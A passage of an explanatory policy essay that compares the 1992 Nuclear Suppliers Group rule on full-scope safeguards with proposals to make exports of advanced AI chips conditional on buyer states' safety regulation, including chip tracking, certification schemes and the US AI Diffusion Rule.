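# Making Access to AI Chips Conditional on the Buyer's Safety Commitments

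## The 1992 nuclear supply rule and the trade in AI chips

Only a handful of countries can supply the advanced chips used to train and run large artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and many more want to buy them. May the suppliers ask a buyer state for safety commitments in return? They might want it to pass AI safety laws or let inspectors into its data centres. Such a demand is a condition of supply, meaning something a buyer must accept or do before an exporter will deliver.

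Since April 1992, the main suppliers of reactors, nuclear fuel and related equipment have had a rule against significant new exports to states outside the five recognised nuclear powers unless the buyer accepts international inspection of all its peaceful nuclear activities, including plants it built without outside help. Whether chip exporters could adopt a similar condition depends partly on what the nuclear rule requires, and its text contains exceptions that this summary omits.

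### What safeguards cover

The inspectors come from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental body in Vienna founded in 1957. Their work, called safeguards, consists of accounting, monitoring and inspection to check that a state does not divert nuclear material to weapons. Much of it is bookkeeping. A plant operator records how much uranium enters, leaves and remains, and inspectors audit the records, take their own measurements and look for discrepancies. They cannot seize a plant or shut it down. The IAEA describes the system as an early warning mechanism that triggers other responses.

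States accept safeguards through agreements with the IAEA, which vary in scope. An item-specific agreement covers only the material, facilities and other items it names. A comprehensive agreement, which nuclear exporters usually call full-scope, covers all nuclear material in the state's territory or under its control anywhere. Comprehensive agreements are by far the more common type because the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 (NPT) requires every member without nuclear weapons to accept one. The IAEA's *Safeguards agreements* reports that 182 states had one in May 2023. India, Israel and Pakistan, which are outside the treaty, have item-specific agreements. In its findings for 2024, the IAEA could vouch only for the safeguarded items in those three countries.

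Apartheid South Africa shows how much the difference can matter. In 1965 a research reactor, SAFARI-1, started up at Pelindaba, the country's nuclear research centre near Pretoria. The United States had supplied it, and over the next ten years sent about 100 kilograms of weapon-grade uranium as fuel, according to the Institute for Science and International Security, a research group in Washington. IAEA safeguards covered the reactor throughout. In the 1970s South Africa built a uranium enrichment plant, known as the Y Plant, at the same site. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, from under 1 per cent in natural uranium to 3–5 per cent for typical reactor fuel and roughly 80 per cent or more for a bomb. South African engineers developed their own enrichment process to avoid international controls, and the government kept the plant outside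 IAEA safeguards.

Kelley's *A Technical Retrospective of the Former South African Nuclear Weapon Programme* (2020) explains that South Africa's item-specific agreement did not oblige it to declare the Y Plant. Kelley, an American weapon engineer, examined the bomb designs for the IAEA in 1993. The plant produced highly enriched uranium from January 1978 to November 1989, except for a two-year stoppage caused by technical problems, according to the South African statements in the IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992). The government used that uranium to build one demonstration device and five complete weapons, and left a seventh device unfinished. It did not need to tamper with the SAFARI-1 reactor or its imported fuel, and it even made some of the reactor's later fuel from Y Plant uranium. Inspectors could therefore check every item on their list each year without seeing any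 of the bomb programme.

Full-scope coverage let inspectors ask for more. South Africa joined the NPT in 1991 and concluded a comprehensive safeguards agreement on 16 September. An IAEA team then examined the Y Plant's records, many of which dated from the mid-1970s, compared them with the plant's electricity use and calculated how much uranium-235 should exist. The calculated amount did not quite match the declared stock. The team thought the likely reason was poor measurement of the depleted uranium left over from enrichment, which the managers had considered of little financial value, and it judged the declared stock consistent with the records.

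Even so, the agency's report of September 1992 contains nothing about finished weapons. South Africa had dismantled them, and President F. W. de Klerk disclosed the programme only in March 1993. Comprehensive safeguards originally accounted for the material a country declared and were much weaker at finding hidden plants. The discovery that Iraq, an NPT member, had run a secret weapon programme up to the Gulf War of 1991 exposed this weakness. The IAEA has since strengthened its methods for detecting undeclared activity, but "full-scope" still describes what a state has agreed to open to inspection, and inspectors have to establish separately whether it has opened everything.

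### The Warsaw statement, clause by clause

Twenty-seven states that had adopted common guidelines for nuclear exports, a group now called the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG), met in Warsaw from 31 March to 3 April 1992. The press statement of the Nuclear Suppliers Group (1992) lists the United States, Russia, France, Germany, Japan and Canada among the participants, but not China. The policy they agreed takes up less than two pages of the IAEA's *Statement on Full-Scope Safeguards* (1992) and consists of four lettered clauses followed by an appeal to all other states.

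Under clause (a), which is the rule itself, suppliers should not authorise the transfer of nuclear facilities, equipment, components, material or technology to a non-nuclear-weapon state unless that state has an IAEA agreement in force covering all the nuclear material in its "current and future peaceful nuclear activities". The rule applies to items on the suppliers' trigger list, so called because exporting one of them triggers a requirement for safeguards. The list covers reactors, nuclear material, heavy water, and plants for enriching uranium, fabricating fuel or reprocessing spent fuel, together with equipment specially designed for such plants.

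The clause requires the agreement to be in force, so a signature or a promise to negotiate is not enough. The words "current and future" extend the commitment to plants that the buyer has not yet built. The clause also does not limit inspections to imports, so a government that wants one foreign reactor must open any enrichment plant it has built itself. South Africa's older agreement had not required it to do this.

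The press statement describes the policy as applying to "all significant, new nuclear exports", but neither adjective appears in clause (a). The restriction to new exports comes from clause (c), which deals with old contracts, and the restriction to significant ones comes from the trigger list and its thresholds. In the version of the guidelines in the IAEA's *Communications Received from Certain Member States* (2000), for instance, shipments of natural uranium to one country are exempt if they total less than 500 kilograms in twelve months.

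The clause applies only to non-nuclear-weapon states. The NPT defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1967, and only five qualify: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. India, Israel and Pakistan therefore count as non-nuclear-weapon states for export purposes, even though they have nuclear weapons. The treaty already required nearly every other state in this category to have a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the IAEA, so the Warsaw rule added a new requirement for very few buyers. This is consistent with the NSG's own history, in the IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026), which reports that almost all the export licences its members have refused were for states with nuclear programmes outside safeguards.

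The exporters of 1992 relied on a commitment that most of the world had already made and an agency that had been checking it for two decades, and they cut off nuclear trade with states that had not made the commitment. No treaty obliges states to open their AI development to inspection, so a chip exporter who wanted a comparable rule would also have to devise a standard of conduct and recruit inspectors.

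Clause (b) deals with safety in the ordinary engineering sense. In exceptional cases, suppliers may authorise a transfer to a state without a comprehensive agreement if they deem it "essential for the safe operation of existing facilities" and safeguards apply to those facilities. Suppliers that intend to approve or refuse such a transfer should inform the others and, where appropriate, consult them. The exception is meant to prevent a rule against bombs from causing a reactor accident. But each supplier judges for itself what is essential. According to *Nuclear Suppliers Group*, an overview by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit organisation in Washington, Russia sold nuclear fuel to India on safety grounds when the rule otherwise barred the sale.

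Under clause (c) the policy does not apply to existing agreements and contracts, although the participants "underline the importance" of bringing all supplies into line with it. The guidelines later set the cut-off at 3 April 1992, or the date of adherence for a supplier that joined afterwards. Items delivered under an older contract still require safeguards, and the supplier undertakes to strive for full-scope coverage as early as possible. *Finally a functional regime* (Stewart, 2025) draws on papers in the national archives to show that British officials read the clause as a presumption that old contracts would soon come into line. But NTI notes that older Russian and Chinese contracts with India and Pakistan continued. A supplier with large existing orders can thus keep supplying a holdout state (one that refuses the commitment) for a long time without breaking the rule.

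The last clause, (d), lets suppliers apply additional conditions of supply as a matter of national policy. The Warsaw text is therefore a minimum, and any supplier government can also ask for, for example, a right to approve what its customers do with the fuel after use.

The participants ended by appealing to all other nuclear exporters to adopt the same policy. The appeal made sense because a refusal has little force if the buyer can get the same reactor elsewhere, and in 1992 China and several other exporters were outside the group.

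### From India's test to the guidelines

The events that led to the 1992 Warsaw rule began on 18 May 1974, when India exploded a nuclear device that it described as peaceful. The device drew on Canadian and American technology. Stewart recounts that Canada had agreed to supply the CIRUS reactor before the IAEA existed, and that no safeguards applied to the reactor. Seven supplier governments began meeting in London in 1975, and by September 1977 fifteen had agreed on common guidelines, which the IAEA published in February 1978.

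The 1977 guidelines applied only to the goods being sold. A buyer had to promise not to use the goods for any nuclear explosive, accept IAEA safeguards on them, protect them against theft and pass them on only under the same terms. Britain, the United States and Canada had pressed for safeguards on all of the buyer's nuclear activities, but France would not agree.

The British explored a compromise in 1975 that they called "contamination". Any facility that handled safeguarded material would come under safeguards, so inspection would spread through a country's nuclear industry along with the imports. American officials doubted that the scheme would work, and the group did not adopt it. However, the guidelines do contain a narrower version. When a supplier transfers an enrichment, reprocessing or heavy-water plant, or the technology for one, the buyer must accept safeguards on any plant of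 the same type that it builds during an agreed period. Conditions can therefore cover later uses of transferred know-how, which is broader than covering only the exported goods but narrower than covering the whole country.

After 1977 the group did not meet again until March 1991. By then a number of suppliers had adopted the full-scope requirement on their own, the discovery of Iraq's programme had alarmed the rest, and France was preparing to join the NPT, so agreement at Warsaw came fairly easily. Strulak (1993), in *The Nuclear Suppliers Group*, who chaired the Warsaw meeting, records the final step: the next plenary, at Lucerne in the spring of 1993, endorsed an amendment that wrote the statement into the guidelines. (The NSG's history of itself gives the date as 1995, but the IAEA circular with the amended paragraph 4 dates from 1993.)

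The group has since made one large exception. In September 2008 it went back to an item-specific condition for India, agreeing to let its members sell trigger-list goods for use in civilian facilities under IAEA safeguards without requiring India to open its military facilities to inspection.

### Rules that each state applies for itself

The 48 governments now in the NSG commit themselves to apply its guidelines through their national laws. The guidelines are not legally binding, and the group does not decide collectively on licence applications. It has no formal secretariat, and Japan's mission in Vienna handles the paperwork. In Hansard (1992), the record of the British Parliament, a minister said a few months after the Warsaw meeting that the supplier states, not the IAEA, carry out the guidelines.

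A company that wants to export reactor parts applies to its own government. Officials check the destination against national law, which should incorporate the Warsaw condition, and approve or refuse the export. If another member thinks the decision is wrong, it can raise the matter in consultations or at the annual plenary, but no tribunal can hear the dispute. Changing the guidelines requires the consent of every member.

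This arrangement makes a supply rule quick to set up, because governments need no treaty and can use their existing licensing powers. It also means the rule is only as strict as the least strict supplier chooses to be. British officials complained in 1992 that, although most members had already announced some form of full-scope requirement, the terms varied and implementation had been "patchy". The common text gave members a standard to hold each other to, but it gave no one the power to enforce it.

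### AI chips and the licences that govern their export

An AI chip is a processor that performs very large numbers of simple calculations in parallel. AI chips developed from graphics processing units, which manufacturers first designed to render images. Researchers began using these units in earnest to train neural networks around 2010–2012. Developers now link thousands of AI chips in a data centre to train a leading model, then use large numbers of them to run it for customers. The usual word for this computing power is "compute", whether the user owns the machines or rents time on them.

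Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, argue that compute is the easiest ingredient of AI for governments to control. People can copy the other ingredients, data and algorithms, and send them across a border in seconds, as they can a finished model, but chips are physical objects that a supplier can withhold. Chips can also be counted, large clusters of them use a conspicuous amount of power, and only a few firms can carry out the main steps in making them. The argument is strongest for the largest systems. Sastry and colleagues point out that some specialised models, including ones with military uses, need far less compute, and a condition on chip supply would do little about those.

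The main production steps sit in different countries:

- Design is largely American. Nvidia is the leading seller, AMD its nearest American competitor, and Google designs chips for its own data centres.
- Fabrication of the most advanced chips takes place mostly in Taiwan, at the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC).
- The extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines that print the finest circuit patterns come from a single firm, ASML in the Netherlands.
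- The fast memory that sits beside the processor comes chiefly from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States.

China also designs and makes AI chips, with Huawei in the lead, but it does so without EUV machines, which the Dutch government does not allow ASML to sell there.

Governments control this trade through export licences, which give official permission to send a controlled item to a particular buyer or destination, usually for a stated use. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department, draws up the list of controlled goods, decides on applications together with other departments, and investigates violations. The United States also claims authority over many chips that foreign factories make with American technology. Since October 2022, BIS has used these powers to restrict sales of the most advanced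 AI chips to China, and it has revised the terms several times.

BIS can attach conditions to a licence, so the legal means of imposing a condition of supply already exist, much as they did for nuclear exporters before Warsaw. The content of those conditions is still an open question, and two distinctions help sort the options. An item-specific condition covers only the exported chips and what the recipient makes with them, while a full-scope condition covers all of the recipient's relevant AI activity, whoever supplied the equipment. A diversion condition is meant to keep chips away from unauthorised places, owners or users, while a conduct condition governs how an authorised recipient develops or deploys AI. The nuclear use of "diversion" can mislead here, because the IAEA's term includes a government turning its own lawfully acquired material into bombs, which for chips would be a matter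 of conduct.

Proposals for what chip exporters should ask for fall into four positions:

- Exporters should require safety rules across the recipient's whole AI sector, on the model of the Warsaw rule.
- Exporters should set conditions on the exported chips alone.
- Exporters should ask for commercial and strategic terms instead of safety terms.
- Exporters should use chip supply to bargain with China.

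## The case for requiring safety rules across a recipient's whole AI sector

Supporters of a full-scope condition point out that AI harms cross borders easily. Someone can use a model to design a biological weapon in one country and release the weapon in another, and a model trained anywhere can reach users worldwide over the internet. A government that strictly regulates its own developers gains limited protection if the same work can move to a country with no rules, and its companies may lose business. Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, fear that this competition for business would push governments into a "race to the bottom".

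On this view, conditions on the exported chips alone are too narrow, because a state could follow the rules on those chips and do its riskiest training on other hardware. South Africa did something similar when it kept SAFARI-1 under inspection while the Y Plant made bomb material. Exporters should therefore apply their conditions to the recipient's whole AI sector, as the Warsaw rule does for nuclear programs. One proposal for doing this relies on an agency that inspects AI, and another on trade bans that certified states apply to all others.

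### The Secure Chips Agreement

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, begins with national law. (He wrote the paper at the University of Cambridge in September 2024 and posted it in July 2025.) Governments would regulate "frontier" training runs, meaning those larger than any yet carried out. They would measure a run by the number of arithmetic steps it takes, called floating-point operations or FLOP, and Belfield uses a threshold of 10²⁶. A developer planning a run above that size would have to:

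- notify the government, submit a risk assessment and, in time, wait for approval
- protect the model against theft
- provide usage reports from its data centres and admit auditors
- submit the model to independent tests before release.

An International AI Agency (IAIA) would then turn these national rules into common standards and monitor compliance. Like the IAEA, it would also work to spread the technology's benefits. Belfield expects the agency to begin with light methods, such as checking that companies have published the safety policies they promised, then move on to remote monitoring and finally to inspections of data centres. Inspections could be limited to randomly chosen racks in the largest clusters, where inspectors would look for tampering with the monitoring equipment. He points out that the IAEA did not have its own model agreement on inspections until the early 1970s, thirteen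 years after its founding.

The Secure Chips Agreement gives states a reason to accept all this, because its members would refuse to export large quantities of state-of-the-art AI chips to any state whose regulation the IAIA had not certified. The agreement is closer to the Warsaw rule than to the NPT, which Belfield presents as its counterpart. The NPT's export clause requires safeguards only on what a supplier provides, whereas Belfield's condition covers every frontier training run in the country, whoever made the chips.

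The condition is full-scope in that sense, but it would not affect most of a country's AI companies. Belfield wants to exclude small-scale computing and chips not made for AI. In an earlier paper, he and his co-authors estimated that state-of-the-art AI chips make up less than 1 per cent of high-end chips and about one in 400,000 of all chips. A university laboratory or a start-up adapting someone else's model would carry on as before.

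He sets out four phases:

1. **Registry.** Each advanced chip receives a unique identifier, and producers, sellers and resellers report every transfer. Reports from six companies would be enough to start: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta.
2. **Chain of custody and audits.** A paper trail shows who is responsible for each chip, and if one disappears, the last recorded holder answers for it. Auditors check a random sample. A frontier cluster needs so many chips that a sample would probably reveal any large diversion.
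3. **On-chip features.** Exporters require hardware that can, for example, confirm a chip's location or stop it working without renewed approval.
4. **Withholding.** Exporters refuse large sales to states outside the IAIA.

The registry, audits and on-chip features are all diversion conditions, and only withholding depends on how a buyer governs AI. Belfield chose this order because he expected the United States and its allies to tighten their controls on smuggling anyway, and doing so would keep the safety condition available without committing anyone to it. There is also a practical reason to build the tracking system early. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), American chip controls assume that someone can check who is using a chip after its sale and notice when it passes through a third country, but they provide neither ability. A safety condition that relied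 on these controls would have the same gap.

### Why exporters might have the leverage

A government that expects to be cut off can try to stockpile chips. Belfield thinks this would fail because new generations appear so quickly that a stockpile is out of date within years or even months. A developer that cannot buy the next generation can no longer compete at the frontier, so each new generation renews the exporters' leverage. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, similarly put the typical life cycle of an AI chip at only a few years.

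However, the stockpiling argument is stronger on competitiveness than on safety. Old chips still work, and better software lets them do more. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) expect better training methods to keep reducing the computing power needed for a highly capable system. A holdout state might fall behind the leaders and still, a few years later, train a system that the leaders would have considered dangerous when they first built it.

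Belfield's second reason is the small number of suppliers. Between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide make each of the dual-use goods on the NSG's lists, while many steps in the chip supply chain have between one and three companies. These companies are in the United States and a few friendly countries, whose governments could start the agreement by themselves. The Warsaw meeting needed twenty-seven governments, which still had to appeal to exporters that were not there.

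Belfield also argues that exporters would refuse to sell chips to a "compute haven", a state that attracts AI developers by leaving them unregulated, as a tax haven attracts money. An unsafe system trained there could harm the exporters, and the haven's companies would undercut theirs by avoiding the cost of compliance. Once exporters refused to sell to havens, he argues, other states would join simply to keep their supply of chips.

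But an exporter objects to being undercut only if it has imposed costly rules at home. An exporter without such rules loses nothing to a haven and gains a customer. In May 2025 the Carnegie Endowment (2025) warned that largely lifting US controls on countries other than China would speed up the offshoring of AI to a group of countries including the Gulf states. An exporting government can evidently consider supplying places that have no regulation of frontier AI.

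### Certification backed by trade bans

Trager and colleagues propose that an International AI Organization (IAIO) certify "jurisdictions", which in practice means states and their regulators. They took the idea from civil aviation, shipping and the control of money laundering. In aviation, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, audits how well each state oversees its airlines and publishes the results. ICAO doesn't penalize states itself, but if the American aviation regulator finds that a country falls short of ICAO standards, it can bar that country's airlines from the United States.

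The main reason for certifying states instead of firms is to protect developers' secrets. To test a frontier model properly, an examiner may need to see how the developer trained it, and a foreign inspector could pass that information on. If each state's own regulator examines its firms, the international body never handles the most sensitive details. National regulators can also act at once against a company that breaks the rules, whereas the IAEA refers violations to the UN Security Council, where great-power politics slows the response. Governments also keep some freedom over how they meet the standard, provided their system works.

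Trager and colleagues sketch a version in which a state would have to license models trained with more than about 10²⁴ FLOP, the companies that train them, and data centres with more than about 1,000 suitable chips. A licensed data centre would account for every such chip it had bought from a manufacturer and refuse service to unlicensed developers. The licence would apply to a data centre wherever its chips came from, which gives the scheme its full scope. A small state without the expertise to monitor its companies could ask the IAIO to do it.

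The scheme excludes military and intelligence systems. Trager and colleagues expect the serious risks to appear first in civilian AI, where most development takes place, and they think arms control would take much longer to negotiate. But the exclusion leaves a government free to move a risky project into its defence ministry.

Certified states would refuse to import goods whose supply chain included an uncertified state's AI, and they could also refuse to export chips and other AI inputs to that state. An export ban would hurt a state that depends on foreign chips. It would do little to a state that makes its own, but the import ban would still affect that state if it wanted to sell AI products abroad. A country could ignore both bans only if it had its own chip industry and a home market big enough to support its developers.

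Imposing the bans on others can also be a condition for a state to keep its own certificate. Punishing a treaty violator normally takes political will, and each government would prefer that another do it. Under this condition, states punish violators by default, and a group of them would have to act together to prevent it. Trager, Kreps and Harack, in *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, suggest that a few major players could start the scheme and let their trade policies draw in the rest. The same design makes the scheme fragile. Trager and colleagues accept that if a key market left, others might follow, leaving only a weaker, voluntary arrangement or none.

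The import ban would be hard to apply. A customs officer can look up an aircraft's registration but has no obvious way to tell which model wrote the software in an imported machine. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that software is harder to control than physical goods. They are more confident that the ban would be legal, because world trade rules allow restrictions that protect life, health or essential security as long as these do not discriminate arbitrarily, and a common international standard makes that condition easier to meet.

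International efforts against money laundering support part of Trager and colleagues' case. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) assesses states and publishes lists of those with weak controls. By 2022, 76 per cent of countries complied with its recommendations, up from 36 per cent in 2012. This is good evidence that states will change their laws to avoid exclusion, but weaker evidence that the laws achieve their purpose, because, as Trager and colleagues note, trends in money laundering are hard to measure.

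### One state under both schemes

A hypothetical mid-sized country, Veldara, has cheap electricity and no AI law. It wants to import 50,000 advanced chips for a new data centre, and it already has a large cluster of Chinese-made ones. Neither proposal contains a full procedure, so one has to infer several steps from the general rules.

To apply under Belfield's scheme, Veldara would join the IAIA, pass a law on frontier training and start tracking its advanced chips, including those in the older cluster. Under the jurisdictional scheme, it would pass licensing laws and either set up a regulator or invite the IAIO to do the monitoring. It would also have to ban AI products from uncertified states, which could mean giving up a supplier or annoying a neighbour before it received any chips.

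The IAIA would monitor companies and clusters, remotely at first and perhaps later on site, while the IAIO would examine Veldara's statutes and judge whether the regulator could enforce them. Belfield calls this difference a matter of degree, since his IAIA also relies on national regulation. An IAIA certificate would lift the agreement's bar on large chip sales. IAIO certification would probably be necessary for chip imports but not sufficient, because exporters may also refuse a sale for geopolitical reasons.

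Now suppose that a Veldaran company uses the Chinese-made cluster for a training run of 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP and tells nobody. On-chip features that exporters had required would not help, because these chips came from somewhere else. The IAIA would have to find the run through usage reports or an inspection. In the jurisdictional scheme, finding it is the Veldaran regulator's job. If the regulator fines the company and withdraws its licence, the state has done what it promised and should keep its certificate. Veldara itself is in breach only if it fails to act. (A run of 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP would have needed a licence under the jurisdictional scheme and escaped Belfield's threshold altogether.)

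Suppose further that the government protects the company. Under the Secure Chips Agreement, members would stop large sales of new chips. The 50,000 already delivered would keep running unless the exporters had a way to disable them, so the pressure would build slowly as the hardware aged. Under the jurisdictional scheme, Veldara would lose its IAIO certificate, and the import ban could close foreign markets to its AI products. That would cost money at once and punish companies that had done nothing wrong. Every other certified state would have to join the ban or risk its own certificate. Neither proposal sets a notice period or provides a right of appeal, and neither would recover the finished model, which the company could have copied abroad on the first day.

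In Belfield's version, readmission depends on the exporters. If a country comes back into compliance, he writes, the participating states "can reassess", but they might have commercial or diplomatic reasons to delay. The IAIO would carry out a new audit and could help Veldara pass it. Trager and colleagues give the example of the Kyrgyz Republic, where an ICAO audit in 2016 found a significant safety concern. Experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States went to train local staff, and the country resolved the problem.

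### Smuggling, hierarchy and China

Belfield raised three objections to his own proposal. One is that a ban on sales encourages smuggling, research into methods that need fewer chips, and efforts to build chip industries elsewhere. He replied that the existing export controls already create these incentives, that smuggling had been "relatively small and insignificant", and that independent supply chains were years if not decades away.

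That reply now seems to underestimate smuggling. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports tighter tracking of chips, cites an estimate that smugglers diverted 140,000 advanced chips to China in 2024, worth $5–7 billion. The estimated total is large even if the chips went to many separate buyers, since Scher and colleagues count a data centre with the equivalent of more than 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips among the very largest. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) describes a single network, broken up by the US Justice Department, that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. A full-scope safety condition would increase demand for smuggled chips, because it would give every uncertified state a reason to buy them.

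The second objection is one that critics have long made to the NPT, that it unfairly divides the world into states that are allowed to have a dangerous capability and states that are not. Belfield expects the same complaint about chips. He names the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia as large importers that might resent a limit on their access. His only answer is the general one that the chip controls already affect the whole world market and will probably stay.

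A supporter could add that certification is open to any state that meets the standard, while the NPT's list of nuclear-weapon states is closed. But states would still be unequally exposed to the penalty. Nobody could easily withhold American-designed chips from the United States, so the Secure Chips Agreement would provide little leverage if the US government ignored the IAIA's standards. The import ban that Trager and colleagues propose could at least affect American AI companies that sell abroad.

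Events since 2024 have made this objection more pressing. The US government's AI Diffusion framework of January 2025 gave eighteen close allies preferential access to chips. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) recounts that the framework also put export controls, for the first time, on the "weights" of the most advanced closed models, the learned numbers needed to run them. In June 2026 the Trump administration forced the American developer Anthropic to cut off foreign access to its most powerful new models. PYMNTS's *Leading AI Execs Call for U.S.-led Coalition to Set AI Rules* (2026) reports that this sharpened allied countries' existing fears of an American "kill switch". International access to the more widely used model returned on 1 July with stricter safeguards. If Washington then asked an ally to make its chip supply conditional on a certificate, the ally would want to know who could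 revoke the certificate.

The last objection is that the agreement would antagonise China. Belfield called this not completely fair, because the 2024 controls cut off all access to advanced chips and his agreement would offer a way back. That reply depended on the ban being complete, but Gomes notes that in August 2025 the US government agreed to let Nvidia and AMD sell the H20 and MI308 chips to China in exchange for 15 per cent of the revenue. Requiring certification for chips that China can already buy would be a new restriction. Belfield also thought it more likely that US allies would set up the IAIA without China, in which case the Chinese government would be seeking approval from a body run by its rivals.

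### Other assumptions that have changed

Belfield based his scheme on national regulation that seemed to be under way. When he wrote, a US executive order required developers to report their largest training runs, and ten countries and the European Union were forming a network of AI safety institutes. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. NIPP, an American security think tank, traces the change of direction through Vice President Vance's speech in Paris that February, when he told delegates he had not come to talk about AI safety, and the decision three months later to rescind the Diffusion framework. Without binding rules for frontier AI, an exporter has no domestic standard that it can ask buyers to meet.

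Support for tracking chips has lasted better. In April 2026 the Chip Security Act, a bill to prevent the illegal shipment or diversion of American chips, was moving through Congress, according to Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026). The bill would require location verification, which is part of Belfield's third phase. His prediction that exporters would strengthen these controls for their own reasons has therefore held up, but stronger controls bring the fourth phase no closer unless exporters also want the safety rules.

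Belfield assumed that progress at the frontier would continue to depend on ever larger training runs. He warned that significant improvements in algorithms would make his scenarios "much less motivating". In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model close to the frontier, despite severe restrictions on its hardware. Scher and colleagues estimate that training R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a twenty-fifth of Belfield's 10²⁶ threshold, and that training gpt-oss-120B, which OpenAI released later that year, took about 5 × 10²⁴. A state could have hosted both projects without breaking a rule set at Belfield's threshold.

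Trager and colleagues' illustrative threshold of 10²⁴ would have covered both. Regulators can also lower a threshold over time, and Al Ramiah and colleagues recommend a standing expert panel for this purpose. But each reduction extends the rules to more companies and smaller data centres, which weakens Belfield's assurance that they would affect only a few giant companies. A lower threshold also gives exporters less leverage, because a state needs fewer chips to do what the condition forbids.

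### Newer proposals of the same kind

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute have drafted a treaty with a much stricter version of the condition. Its members would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. They would also place every cluster larger than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, in a monitored facility. Members could normally buy AI chips from one another, while sales to non-members would face a presumption of denial. Scher and colleagues describe access to chips as an incentive to join.

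The treaty addresses the objection about China by putting China and the United States jointly in charge of an executive council, where each has a veto. Sales of chipmaking equipment, even between members, would need the council's unanimous approval, because a state might otherwise join, buy the machines to make its own chips and then leave. Neither Belfield nor Trager and colleagues consider this kind of breach in detail. However, the treaty would prohibit the frontier training that Belfield wants to make safe, and Scher and colleagues say the political will for such a treaty does not yet exist.

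Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, proposes a "safety-conditioned export framework" that attaches the rules to the chips themselves. New chips would contain tamper-resistant modules and meet three requirements: a signed record of each large training run, a lock that ties the most capable models to approved machines, and regular check-ins. A chip that missed a check-in would run at reduced performance. The requirements would not limit what anyone may train. Regional authorities under bodies such as the African Union or Mercosur would check compliance, so that rich exporters would not be the only judges. Regional checking answers the complaint about hierarchy better than Belfield's proposal does, but the framework would cover a state's whole AI sector only if every manufacturer fitted the modules. Gomes accepts that older chips would remain outside it for years.

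The heads of the leading AI companies have moved partway toward this policy. At a closed lunch during the G7 summit in June 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed a US-led coalition that would exclude China and cooperate on access to frontier models and on trade in chips and critical components. Reports of the meeting, which PYMNTS describes as thin on details, mention no requirement that a buyer regulate its developers. In September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called for independent evaluators inside each frontier company, common safety standards among companies in democratic countries, and an attempt at coordination with authoritarian governments. If the coalition adopted those standards, its members would control most of the chips and have a rule to ask of buyers, so they could begin Belfield's fourth phase without waiting for a new agency.

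## The case for conditions on the exported chips alone

An exporter that sets conditions only on the chips it sells can start without an agreed safety standard, inspectors or foreign governments' permission to inspect. Exporters would need all three before they could certify a buyer's whole AI sector. The buyer, usually a company, promises to keep the chips at a stated address, protect them and turn away certain customers. If it breaks the promise, the exporter stops selling to it.

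American law already permits conditions on chip exports. Tao Burga, a technology fellow at the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, points out in *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* that the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets BIS set conditions for access to licences. Since 2007, as Gomes recounts, BIS has also run a "validated end-user" programme. It approves a company once, and the company can then receive controlled goods without a new licence for every shipment, in return for monitoring and promises about use. Conditions can loosen a control as well as tighten it. In January 2026, BIS ended the presumption of denial for sales to China of chips in the class of Nvidia's H200, for applicants who met a list of conditions (BIS 2026). BIS made both changes by regulation, without a treaty.

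Compliance is also easier to check when the condition covers a known set of goods. The exporter has a delivery record, so an inspector can go to the address and count the goods, as the IAEA did at SAFARI-1.

Finally, conditions on the chips alone do not require the exporter to decide what makes AI safe. Governments that disagree about which models are dangerous, or whether any are, can still agree that chips sold to a company in Kuala Lumpur should not be diverted to Shenzhen. Nuclear suppliers settled for conditions on the exported goods alone in 1977, which gave them a workable rule fifteen years before they could agree on a broader one.

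### The AI Diffusion Rule

The fullest design so far is the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration published in its last week, in January 2025. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) argues that advanced models could help people build weapons of mass destruction, mount cyberattacks and run mass surveillance, but also that companies abroad would find valuable uses for AI that American firms would miss. The rule was therefore designed to let chips spread while keeping the largest training clusters in countries with a low risk of diversion or misuse.

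The rule required a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world and sorted destinations into three groups. Eighteen close partners, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan, could receive chips with few restrictions. Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo, which include China, faced a presumption of denial. In the third group, which covered most of the world, the number of chips a buyer could get depended on the duties it was willing to accept.

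BIS set the limits in total processing performance (TPP), which is roughly a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An Nvidia H100 scores a little under 16,000. In H100 equivalents, the limits in the regulations that BIS (2025) issued work out as follows:

| Route | Who could use it | Approximate limit |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders, no licence | Any company outside the embargoed group | 1,700 chips a year |
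| Ordinary licence | Buyers in the middle group | 50,000 chips per country for 2025–2027, shared among all buyers |
| National validated end user | A company approved for one country | 40,000 chips per country in early 2025, rising to 320,000 in 2027 |
| Universal validated end user | A company based in the United States or one of the eighteen partners | 25 per cent of its AI computing power outside those countries, and 7 per cent in any one country outside them |

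American companies with universal status also had to keep at least half their AI computing power in the United States.

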